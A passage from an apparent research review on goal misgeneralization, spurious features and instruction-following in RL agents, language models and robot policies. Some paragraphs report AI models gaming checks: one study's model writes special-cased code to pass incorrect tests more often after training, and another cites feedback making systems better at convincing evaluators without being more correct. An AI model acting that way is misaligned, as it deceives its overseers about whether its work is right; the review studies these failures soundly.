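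Chen and colleagues' remedy, IMPEC, chooses more informative comparisons. It picks the recording whose place in an overall ranking would most reduce uncertainty about the reward network, and asks the person enough questions to place it. The ranking then shows how that recording compares with every other one in it, without further questions. Over five training runs, the average return in a task with lava rose from 8.70 with ordinary preference learning to 17.65 with IMPEC, and the spread between runs fell from 12.83 to 1.97. The return for fetching a key rose only from 10.60 to 11.52, and every method did badly at finding a door. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

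Average performance depended mainly on how many of the five runs had learned to reward the spurious feature, which happened fairly often with the older methods. IMPEC is also limited to the recordings it has. If the agent stopped only at the goal in every recording, no ranking of them could show that calm water was the wrong aim.

### Which feature does the learner choose?

Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, trained to reach a yellow line, usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. A natural explanation is that colour is easier to learn than shape, since pixels encode colour directly. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed that the original experiment shrank each image before the agent saw it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth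 of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and its training levels.

Most of these agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line, but many chose the line when it was green instead of red. This happened because the agent receives the screen as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent that has learned to find its target in the green grid can still detect a green line there, regardless of how it responds to shape. On black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. Their choice between these two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line.

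So the apparent preference for colour came largely from an arbitrary choice of colour channel, though at least one agent seemed to have learned something about shape. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and it navigated as well as the rest.

This is a problem for Starace's condition. On a black background, the yellow line looks the same in the red and green grids, so neither should be much easier to learn from. Each agent still settled on one grid or some mixture, and changing the seed was enough to change which, so chance can decide between features that are about equally easy to learn.

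Where one feature really is easier, theory supports Starace. Yang and Dziugaite (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved that examples with a spurious feature become distinguishable by the network's output early in training. If the feature has little enough noise, it almost completely determines the output on most examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a simplified network to learn the spurious feature first:

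β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and the real feature in the input, and α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the correct answer. If the spurious feature always agrees (α = 1), it only has to be stronger than the real feature for the learner to rely on it. If it agrees 95% of the time, it has to be about 11% stronger. If it agrees half the time, it is useless for predicting the answer, and the learner won't rely on it however strong it is.

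Strength is only one measure of how easily a feature is learned. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) links a feature's simplicity to how much it varies along its most variable direction. The order in which a network learns features also doesn't determine which ones it relies on after training. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that simpler spurious features slow down the learning of the real ones, but networks can still go on to learn the real ones fully, while keeping the spurious ones.

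Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, tested the condition more fairly by setting the difficulty of the real feature in advance. They measured difficulty by how complicated a curve the network needed to separate the two classes. A network of fixed size relied more on the spurious feature when the curve was more complicated. When a straight line was enough, ordinary training went wrong only if at least about 99% of the examples carried the correlation.

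In another of their tasks, the two classes overlapped on the real feature, so it could not classify every example correctly, but the spurious feature could do so in training. Networks again relied on the spurious feature because it predicted the training labels better, and ease of learning had little to do with it.

Starace's condition is therefore too strict. An easier spurious feature is a common cause of the problem, but a more predictive one or an unlucky random seed can also cause it. The condition is also circular if the only evidence that a feature was easier is that the network came to rely on it.

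### Does scale reduce causal confusion?

Most of these experiments used small networks. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained imitators with up to 1.2 billion parameters on recordings of people playing 3D video games. They report less causal confusion with larger models and more data.

They began with a toy version of the brake-light problem. The network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on in the previous step, and three random numbers. It has to learn to brake for obstacles and ignore the light. The score was

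c = log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on),

which is high for a network that responds to the obstacle and ignores the light. Deeper networks reached high scores faster. A network with no hidden layers made no progress at all, although it could have represented the right answer. It failed because of how training searched for a solution, and not because the solution was beyond it.

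The toy data contain the evidence needed to reject the light. If an obstacle stays for ten steps, the light is off in the first step, but the expert brakes anyway. One step after the obstacle has gone, the light is still on, but the expert doesn't brake. These distinguishing situations are rare, but a better learner can make more use of them. CoinRun's training levels contain no such situations, so even for a larger network trained on them, both features would predict equally well.

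Yue and colleagues could not measure causal correctness directly in the game-playing models, so they replaced some of the video frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, kept the record of past actions unchanged, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change means the model is using the screen and not just continuing its previous actions. This change generally increased with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset.

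A high score doesn't show that a model relies on the right part of the screen, because a model that relies on the wrong part, such as a brake light, also reacts when the frames change. The score also kept rising after models had begun to overfit their training data. The result is therefore good evidence that scale reduces one kind of causal confusion, copying past actions, but little evidence about spurious features in the image. It also doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of size, because the 600-million-parameter model had 9 layers and the 300-million-parameter model had 20.

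Sreekumar and Boddeti's results on much smaller networks suggest that whether size helps depends on how reliable the real feature is. When it was hard to learn but fully reliable, larger networks relied less on the spurious feature. When the classes overlapped, larger networks relied more on the spurious feature, especially if few training examples broke the correlation. A large network can learn a complicated real feature, but it can also exploit a spurious one more thoroughly when no fully reliable feature is available.

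In some designs the shortcut is part of the training target, so scale doesn't remove it. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, from November 2026, starts with a large robot model that nearly succeeds and adds a small network to correct it. A human operator takes over when the robot errs, and the small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the large model's:

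correction = operator's action − model's action

If the small network receives the model's action as an input, it can include that action in its output with the sign reversed. When the two outputs are added, the model's action cancels, and the small network has to produce the operator's whole action. The paper proves that learning the correction is then identical to learning the operator's whole action, and says that no amount of data removes the shortcut. By the same proof, though, a big enough network with enough data would become a good imitator of the operator. The shortcut is a problem in practice because a small network with a few corrections can't do a job at which the large model has already failed.

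The solution is to withhold the model's action from the small network. With two hours of human corrections, the full system raised a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%. The designers knew exactly which input to remove, just as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* had identified the previous action as the cause. The 2026 paper notes that each known form of causal confusion has needed either its own fix or the general but laborious remedy of asking the expert again, and that no specific fix has been shown to work on another form.

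## Can a goal misgeneralize when the specification is correct?

A goal can misgeneralize even when every reward in training is correct, as Shah and colleagues showed with several trained agents. This is the main objection to the ambiguity hypothesis, because it suggests that better specifications may not solve the problem. The reply is that correct feedback can still be ambiguous, because the learner receives it only in training situations.

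### Correct rewards and wrong goals

In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The agent earns no points for collecting shields, so the best policy is to collect them while monsters are around and then switch to apples.

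Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, but trained agents often destroy them all later in the episode. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. They did shift somewhat towards apples, so their goal lay somewhere between "always prefer shields" and the intended one. The agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters during training, and they behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents.

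The rewards in the short episodes were enough to identify the right goal. The agents sometimes gained points for eating apples and never for picking up shields, so a person studying the record could work out that only apples were worth points. But this kind of training favours whatever policy scores well, and "always prefer shields" scores well as long as there are monsters. The record showed which events brought reward but left the choice of policy ambiguous.

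In a second environment, Tree Gridworld, the agent never stops learning, so there is no separate test phase. It gains a point for each tree it chops, and new trees grow more slowly when fewer are left. By Shah and colleagues' formula, the chance of a new tree is about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so unskilled that chopping faster always gained it more points, so "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" called for the same improvements. As its skill grew, the two goals began to call for different behavior. In most copies of the environment, the agent cut down every tree and then gained almost no points for a long time before it learned restraint. In versions where trees could not grow back from zero, it never recovered.

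The agent that kept following a misleading partner around coloured spheres had even more information. It received its past reward as an input, so it could have stopped following after the first penalty and explored on its own. Its designers had never rewarded it for following, though they had trained it to predict the partner's position. Every partner in training knew the right order, so following one had always been a good strategy. A signal that conveys the task during deployment therefore doesn't help an agent that hasn't learned to act on it.

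### A clear instruction with misleading examples

Shah and colleagues also tested a written instruction, using Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher's task was to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. The prompt briefly described the task and gave ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. They then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

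Gopher generalized correctly to problems with one and three unknowns. With no unknowns, it asked a needless question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied "6", it answered 8. It could do the sum, but it behaved as if it had to ask at least one question first.

The instruction had covered this case. It described a system that evaluates expressions "involving zero or more unknown variables" and gives the answer once it knows all the values. But the examples were compatible with always asking something, and Gopher followed that pattern. A needless question is a trivial failure, and "ask at least once" is closer to a habit than a goal. Still, the case counts against expecting a clear instruction to be enough, because Gopher had one in its prompt.

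### Was the feedback correct?

A program gives the rewards in the gridworlds, so they are easier to check for errors than the human feedback behind InstructGPT's theft advice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that about 40 contractors helped to produce demonstrations and rankings of answers. A reward model trained on the rankings then supplied the reward for training InstructGPT. Helpfulness came first in training, but the researchers asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what the researchers "really care about".

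Deciding whether the goal misgeneralized or the specification was wrong requires knowing whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal to the harmful advice. For CoinRun, one can answer the equivalent question by moving the coin and running the reward program. No such program computes human raters' preferences, and the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed, in a personal communication to Shah and colleagues, that some raters, but not all, would have favoured the harmful answers.

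When the reward comes from a learned model, one failure can be a generalization error at one stage of training and a specification error at the next. Suppose the raters would have preferred a refusal, but the reward model had been trained on too few harmful questions and gave the theft advice a high score. The reward model would then have misgeneralized, and InstructGPT would have done what its reward encouraged. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also points out that both kinds of failure can occur together.

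These difficulties make it hard to estimate how common goal misgeneralization is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little evidence that it was then a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are little help in estimating its frequency. But evidence would also be scarce if people can't easily tell the failure apart from a bad specification.

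A model can learn the wrong behavior even from carefully checked answers. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on coding problems that each included one incorrect test case. The researchers prompted the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the incorrect ones. They kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and trained the model on them without that prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model then wrote dishonest solutions more often than before training.

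The final answers were right, but the training examples also included the model's reasoning. Half of the reasoning samples mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. A footnote distinguishes this from goal misgeneralization, because the training data were not underspecified relative to the test data. But in the wide sense of "specification", the reasoning was part of the demonstration, so only the answers were correctly specified. The effect also depends on the model, since the same training made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini less dishonest, though both had started with high rates of dishonesty.

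### A clear reward function and an ambiguous sample

Shah and colleagues trace the failure to underspecified feedback, which supports the reply to their objection. The rewards in CoinRun's training levels were correct, but they fit more than one goal.

Friedl and colleagues state the problem formally. Let U be the reward function used in training, V another reward function, and S the set of training conditions. Training is ambiguous between U and V if

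best policies under U = best policies under V, in every condition in S.

Suppose that in some condition outside S, every policy that is best under V is very bad under U. An agent that pursues V everywhere is then perfect in training but fails in that condition. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce this agent if it does not favor some agents over others among those that are perfect in training, however good the feedback is.

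The proof shows that correct feedback alone can't guarantee the right goal, but it doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong. Real training methods have inductive biases that favor some policies over others, and a helpful bias could lead to the intended goal every time. The proof's condition is also stricter than necessary in practice. In Monster Gridworld, the wrong policy only had to score about as well as the right one.

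Friedl and colleagues apply the result to honesty. Suppose a model is trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. "Say whether the code is correct" and "predict the engineer's label" give the same answers on those examples. They differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, and perfect training labels can't determine which one the model has learned.

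The situation is worse if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, because every optimal agent will then predict the engineer's label instead of answering honestly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar experiment, in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In that case the feedback itself was wrong, so misgeneralization isn't needed to explain the result.

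The reply also assumes that the reward function would be right in the situations missing from training. CoinRun's reward function would be, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* warns that reward functions may be misspecified in rare distinguishing levels. A designer who never thought of a situation is unlikely to have checked how the reward function would score it.

### Which rewards can the data tell apart?

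A reward function is identifiable from some source of data if enough of that data would rule out every alternative. Shah and colleagues give a simple example where this fails. An assistant learns to book flights by watching a traveller, Alice, choose them. It assumes that Alice scores each flight by

score = a · cost + b · stops + c · night,

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. Alice's real weights (a, b, c) are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes all three. In one choice, she takes a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. By her weights, the three score −10, −12 and −13.

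The assistant happens to learn the weights (1, −5, 2), which give scores of 9, 1 and 3. It predicts Alice's choice correctly, but these weights imply that she *likes* expensive night flights. The mistake shows when she must choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight costing 5 and a night flight costing 9. Alice would score them −5 and −12, but the assistant scores them 5 and 11, so it books the wrong one. Alice made no errors in training. She always chose the non-stop flight in the examples the assistant saw, so her choices revealed too little about her preferences on cost and night flights.

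More choices of a different kind would correct the assistant, but some ambiguities would remain. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out, for each of several kinds of data, which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. They call this problem partial identifiability.

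Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Suppose each state s has a number Φ(s), and a new reward function adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount, the weight on the next step relative to the current one. The amount added for entering a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it, so over a whole run only the amount subtracted for the starting state remains. The total reward of every run from the same start changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Skalse and colleagues found that, for most kinds of data, the ambiguity is harmless if the agent uses the learned reward to find the best policy in the *same* environment.

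A reward function that fits an expert's demonstrations can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose pressing a button turns on a green or a red light with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 in both cases. A reward of 10 for green and −8 for red has the same average. The expert decides whether to press the button before seeing the light, so the demonstrations look the same under both reward functions. If the button always turns on the red light in a new environment, pressing it is worth 1 under the true reward and −8 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when demonstrations constrain only such averages, the learned reward can take any value for actions whose consequences have changed.

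Having a person compare short clips of behaviour, including single steps, removes this ambiguity because the comparisons will show that green and red are equally good. In Skalse and colleagues' ordering, such comparisons are strictly less ambiguous than demonstrations. This supports the ambiguity hypothesis, since the form of the specification affects how many tasks are consistent with it. The result assumes unlimited data and a particular pattern of human error.

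CoinRun's ambiguity is different because it concerns situations that could not occur in training. Skalse and colleagues show that even knowing the exact total reward of every possible run does not constrain the rewards in unreachable situations. No run in the training levels could reach a coin in mid-level, so the reward for reaching one could not be inferred from those totals. Comparing clips can resolve the ambiguity only if a clip shows a coin there, and that clip is itself a distinguishing situation. Skalse and colleagues conclude that when the reachable situations in training and deployment are very different, the learned reward depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias. Their analysis is about learning a reward function from data, whereas the CoinRun agent learned a policy directly, but the same evidence is missing in both cases.

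### How ambiguity and confounding interact

A learner can receive an ambiguous signal without having confounded training data, and vice versa. In the table below, a specification is clear if the signals the learner receives would identify the task by themselves. A bare success signal is ambiguous because it doesn't indicate what caused the success. Data are confounded if the intended goal and a proxy are made to fit every example equally well, for instance by a level generator that always puts the coin beside the wall.

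| | Confounded data | Unconfounded data |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous specification** | CoinRun with the coin always at the end: the agent runs past a coin placed elsewhere | CoinRun with coins spread over the last fifth of the level: the agent collects coins anywhere |
| **Clear specification** | Gopher with an instruction covering "zero or more" unknowns, but two in every example: it asks "What's 6?" | The same instruction with some examples that have no unknowns (hypothetical): words and examples agree that no question is needed |

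The top row shows that varied data can make up for an ambiguous signal. When Shah and colleagues kept CoinRun's reward the same and changed only the coin's position in training, the agent learned the right goal. The left column is harder to interpret because CoinRun and Gopher differ so much. A fair test would give the same learner the same confounded examples, once with an instruction and once without.

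*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested which feature two versions of GPT-3, a base model and one further trained to follow instructions, used when two features fit the labels equally well. Each prompt contained 16 labelled texts. For example, every text with one label was a positive film review, and every text with the other was a negative restaurant review. The researchers then tested the models on texts where the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

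The figures below, averaged over several tasks, show how often each model followed the feature the researchers intended when it was the less standard one, such as a review's length instead of its sentiment.

| Prompt | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded examples, no instruction | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Confounded examples, with an instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Half the examples separate the features, no instruction | 65.5% | 51.6% |

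The instruction helped the instruction-trained model about as much as better examples did, but it did not help the base model. Even the successes were modest, since a model that favoured neither feature would score 50%. Si and colleagues found that both remedies worked poorly against a strong bias. The instruction-trained model kept classifying reviews by sentiment when the instructions, or even the examples, favoured a feature such as punctuation. Their study did not test the two remedies together, so the fourth combination is missing here too.

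### A worked example in odds

Odds make it easier to see how bias, data and instructions combine. Suppose a learner's inductive bias favours the proxy over the intended goal by 9 to 1, so the odds of the intended goal are 1/9, a probability of 10%. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by a factor for each piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × factor for the data × factor for the instruction

Each factor is the probability of the evidence if the designer wants the intended goal, divided by its probability if the designer wants the proxy. A CoinRun level with the coin at the end is equally likely either way, so its factor is 1. The combined factor for a million such levels is also 1, so the odds stay at 1/9.

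Now suppose the instruction is "get the coin", and a designer who wants the coin is 50 times as likely to write it as one who wants the agent to reach the wall. The result is

1/9 × 1 × 50 = 50/9 ≈ 5.6,

so the intended goal now has a probability of 50/59, or about 85%. The instruction has overcome the bias even though the data are still confounded.

If the learner ignores the instruction, perhaps because it never needed one in training, the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 10%, however clear the instruction is. If the learner gives the instruction half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale, the factor is √50, about 7.1, and the probability is 44%, so the proxy is still more likely. Situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy can raise the probability without any instruction. If each one favours the intended goal by 5 to 1, three independent ones multiply the odds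 by 125 and raise the probability from 10% to 93%.

A neural network doesn't have to calculate any of this. For a trained agent, the odds can stand for how often training would end with each goal. For language models, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) provides some evidence that the comparison with Bayes' rule is useful. It treats the examples in a prompt as evidence, and direct changes to the model's internal activity as shifts in its starting odds. This approach correctly predicted that behaviour would follow an S-shaped curve as examples were added, rising suddenly in the middle.

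Si and colleagues' averages give a rough idea of the factor by which an instruction multiplied the odds in practice. For the instruction-trained model, the odds of following the intended feature rose from 0.44 to 1.21, a factor of about 2.8. For the base model, the factor was about 0.9, so the instruction made it slightly less likely to follow the intended feature. These figures pool many tasks and come from models tested in January 2023, but both factors are far below the 50 in the example.

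## Does describing the task in language help agents and robots?

Language can help agents and robots learn the intended task, but adding a sentence to the input often isn't enough. The learner must be able to interpret the words, and its training must favor using them. Many robot policies that receive instructions still choose actions based on how the scene looks. In reward learning, language has helped more when researchers also used it during training to rule out irrelevant features.

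### An instruction that never changes

Suppose an agent with a randomly initialised network receives the words "get the coin" in every CoinRun training level. The network turns the words into the same list of numbers in every level, so they act like a constant added to its other calculations, and random letters would work just as well. This training can't teach the agent that "coin" refers to the round yellow object, so the instruction can't turn it back towards a coin placed mid-level.

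Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, give a general version of this argument for robots. Let ℓ be the instruction, v the camera image and a the action. The information that actions and instructions share, beyond what the image already provides, is

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v),

where H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. A constant instruction leaves no uncertainty, so the shared information is zero, and a policy can fit the training data perfectly without reading the instruction.

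The agent therefore has to learn what the words mean from variation across tasks or from pretraining on other data that links words to images. For example, training levels could contain both a coin and a gem, with instructions that sometimes name the coin and sometimes the gem.

Pretraining alone may not be enough to make an agent follow an instruction. Kim, Seo and colleagues, in *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, trained a CoinRun imitator on 500 recordings of an expert, in which the coin was always at the far right and the instruction was always "The goal is to collect the coin." The imitator processed the screen and the sentence with a network pretrained on images and text, but it often missed coins in new places. The pretrained network may well have represented coins, but moving right fit the recordings as well as going to the coin.

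Their remedy uses CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, to score how well each screen matches the instruction. The policy receives a running total based on these scores instead of a fixed sentence, so its input changes as the agent approaches the coin. This method beat the text-conditioned imitator in CoinRun and in two mazes. With a version of CLIP tuned on the recordings, the CoinRun agent reached 72% of the success rate of an expert trained on levels with moved coins.

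Part of the gain may come from having a changing signal of progress, whatever the words mean. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a smaller network that had no pretraining, the agent still scored 62%, compared with 63% for CLIP before tuning. The smaller network had only one instruction to learn from, so it could hardly have learned what "coin" means. These scores also include some luck, because an agent that just runs right will bump into some of the coins.

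An instruction can also specify only some of the possible goals. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied a simple environment with this limitation in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, often for no apparent reason. They explore the explanation that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues, which they call "implicit goal conditioning". If this is right, an agent whose instruction leaves the goal open may pursue one the designer didn't intend, depending on those features.

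### When the scene gives the task away

The inequality above also applies when instructions vary. Suppose a robot learns a hundred tasks, each recorded in its own scene. Images of a cabinet always come with "open the cabinet" and images of a bottle with "pick up the bottle", so the image predicts the instruction and H(ℓ | v) is close to zero. Lian and colleagues argue that most robot datasets are like this, because a human operator usually repeats one task many times in a fixed scene.

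Lian and colleagues tested the idea on vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on networks pretrained on images and text. These models take camera images and an instruction as input and produce movements. They trained one model with instructions and one without on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Three of LIBERO's four task groups have a single task for each scene, while the fourth, called Goal, has several tasks for the same scene.

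| LIBERO group | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The Goal group has ten tasks, so a policy that picked one at random would be right about 10% of the time. The instructions in this group carry about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) of information that the scene lacks. In the other groups, the instructions add almost no information, and a policy can score over 85% without them.

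Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, found the same pattern with a much smaller policy. It succeeded at 95.8% of the Goal tasks with instructions and 9.2% without them. On RoboTwin 2.0, a two-armed benchmark where each scene identifies its task, removing the instructions raised success from 75.8% to 78.5%. They trained with a single random seed, so this small gain may be due to chance.

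Lian and colleagues conclude that such data prevent a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already captures. This is right about what the data can teach, but a pretrained model may respond to words before its robot training starts, and the data don't necessarily remove that ability. Their own remedy adds a term to the training objective:

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

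Here π(a | v, ℓ) is the policy with the instruction, and p(a | v) predicts the action from the image alone. An action earns credit if it makes the instruction easier to guess than it is from the image alone. The method raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% in simulated scenes that looked different from the training recordings. It relies on some ambiguity in the scenes, because if the image completely determined the instruction, no action could make it easier to guess.

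Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, deliberately created a misleading correlation. They trained policies on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles, so that the instruction named one task while the angle was the one paired with the other task in training. They measured a *shortcut rate*, the share of swapped trials in which the robot attempted the task paired with the angle.

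With the largest difference in angle, the shortcut rate was 99% for π0 and 100% for π0.5, two large vision-language-action models, and 0% for SmolVLA, a much smaller one. SmolVLA still usually failed to carry out the instruction, succeeding in only 10% of the swapped trials. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced SmolVLA's pretrained vision-language network with others and kept the robot data the same, shortcut rates generally rose. As in the maze experiments, the outcome depended partly on the learner's inductive bias.

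They then tried to make the visual cue harder to use with a method called task scrubbing. It adds a small network that predicts the task from the image features, and trains the policy's visual part to make those predictions fail. The visual features therefore keep changing, and the instruction becomes a more stable signal of the task. For π0, success in swapped trials rose from 0% to 48%, and the shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%. For π0.5, the method worked in two of three training runs, and success in ordinary trials fell from 66% to 45%. On a real robot that had to place a cup to the left or right, one SmolVLA variant's success in swapped trials rose from 0% to 100%.

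A designer would find this method harder to use than the results suggest. Gerigk and colleagues chose its strength for each model partly by checking success in swapped trials, which require knowing the distinguishing situations, and a designer may not know them. They also tested the method only on pairs of tasks. A more direct method, penalising attention to the image, made language the main influence on the policies' internal action signals, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of swapped trials.

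### Do robot policies use their instructions?

A simple test is to spoil the instruction and see whether the robot fails. *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) did this with four policies on VIMA-Bench, a set of simulated tabletop tasks whose instructions mix words with pictures, as in "put the [picture of an object] on the [picture of another]".

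One policy succeeded 82.7% of the time in the easiest test, where only the positions of the objects were new. When random words replaced the real ones, it still succeeded 56.7% of the time. The instruction's pictures still showed which objects the task involved, so this result alone doesn't prove that the policy was ignoring its instructions. Removing the whole instruction is a better test, and the policy still succeeded 52.4% of the time. Some of those successes came from trial and error, but even when a single mistake counted as failure, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. Another policy, which differed only in how it combined the instruction with the scene, fell to 7.0% under the same conditions.

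The order of the inputs was part of the explanation. These policies received the objects in the scene as a list, and the simulator always put the container first, the object to move second and the distractors last. When Parekh and colleagues shuffled the list but left the instruction unchanged, the first policy's success fell from 82.7% to 40.9%. The list order was a spurious feature, like the coin's position in CoinRun, but was much harder to notice because it didn't appear in the picture of the scene.

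Newer policies do respond to their instructions to some extent. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested four policies on LIBERO and RoboTwin 2.0, replacing either a noun in the instruction or the whole sentence. Both changes affected performance, though how much depended on the task. For two of the policies, changing a noun lowered performance most on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task.

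A policy can respond to its instruction without carrying it out. *ReSteer* (2026) uses the shared information between actions and instructions, the quantity in Lian and colleagues' inequality, to find moments when a policy is ignoring its instruction. The measure is close to zero at those moments, but it can be high for a policy that makes different erratic movements for different instructions and never completes the task.

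### Following the words to the wrong place

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found a subtler failure in which the robot responds to the instruction but still goes to the wrong place. They tested six vision-language-action models and recorded where the gripper first closed. In the first test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five models almost always went to where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

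Either the familiar scene or the object's name could explain this result, because both pointed to the old place. To separate the two, the researchers kept a familiar scene but asked for a different object in it. Three models, including SmolVLA, went where the scene's original task would have taken them, regardless of the new instruction. (SmolVLA had avoided the camera-angle shortcut in Gerigk and colleagues' test, so resistance to one spurious cue doesn't guarantee resistance to another.) The other three, all from the π family, changed direction, but they mostly went to where the newly requested object had been during training.

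For the π models, "butter" worked largely as a label for a memorised location, so a code number would have served as well. The policies used the instruction to tell the tasks apart, but they had learned the wrong meaning for it, because going to the butter and going to its usual location had always required the same movement in training.

In π0.5, the correct meaning was also present. When the researchers moved an object, the model's internal attention from the object's name shifted to its new position. Its instruction can influence its actions by two routes. One passes through the image, where the name can pick out the object, and the other goes directly from the words to the action. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn and counted how often the gripper reached a moved object, using a stricter criterion than before:

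| Route blocked | Moved objects reached, of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Directly from words to action | 64 |

So the route through the image guided the arm to the object, while the direct route sent it to the object's old place. With the direct route blocked, the model still reached 199 of 200 objects in the original scenes. Both routes led to the same place in those scenes, so training did little to favor one over the other.

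Because of this conflict, strengthening the instruction as a whole can make the robot perform worse. One method amplifies the difference between the model's output with and without the instruction. It reduced successful reaches for a moved can of alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the gripper usually closed on the butter that was now where the soup had been.

Zhang and colleagues instead amplified only the effect of the image route and removed that of the direct route. This required no retraining and raised the share of moved objects reached in the LIBERO Object tasks from 22.0% to 52.6%, and full task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The correction needs a model that can already find the named object. When that object was a bottle of barbecue sauce, the model attended to it little more than to other objects, and neither part of the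 correction helped.

### Using language to mark what matters

The robots described so far received the instruction as an input and had to work out how to use it. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) also uses the instruction to restrict what the robot can learn. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations. In the experiments, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. A user demonstrates a path and says, for example, "Stay away from the laptop." The path might also happen to pass close to the person, so the demonstration alone fits several reward functions.

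Their baseline is an ordinary language-conditioned method. It learns a reward r(s | ℓ) that depends on the state s and the instruction ℓ, and it assumes that people choose trajectories with probability

p(τ | ℓ) ∝ exp R(τ | ℓ),

where R is the total reward of trajectory τ. Training looks for the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable. The instructions vary here, because the simulated users have different preferences about five features, such as the distance to the laptop and the angle of the mug. The baseline therefore has a reason to use language, but it still overfits to spurious correlations. An instruction about the laptop can select a different reward function from an instruction about the table, but nothing stops either function from also depending on where the person is standing.

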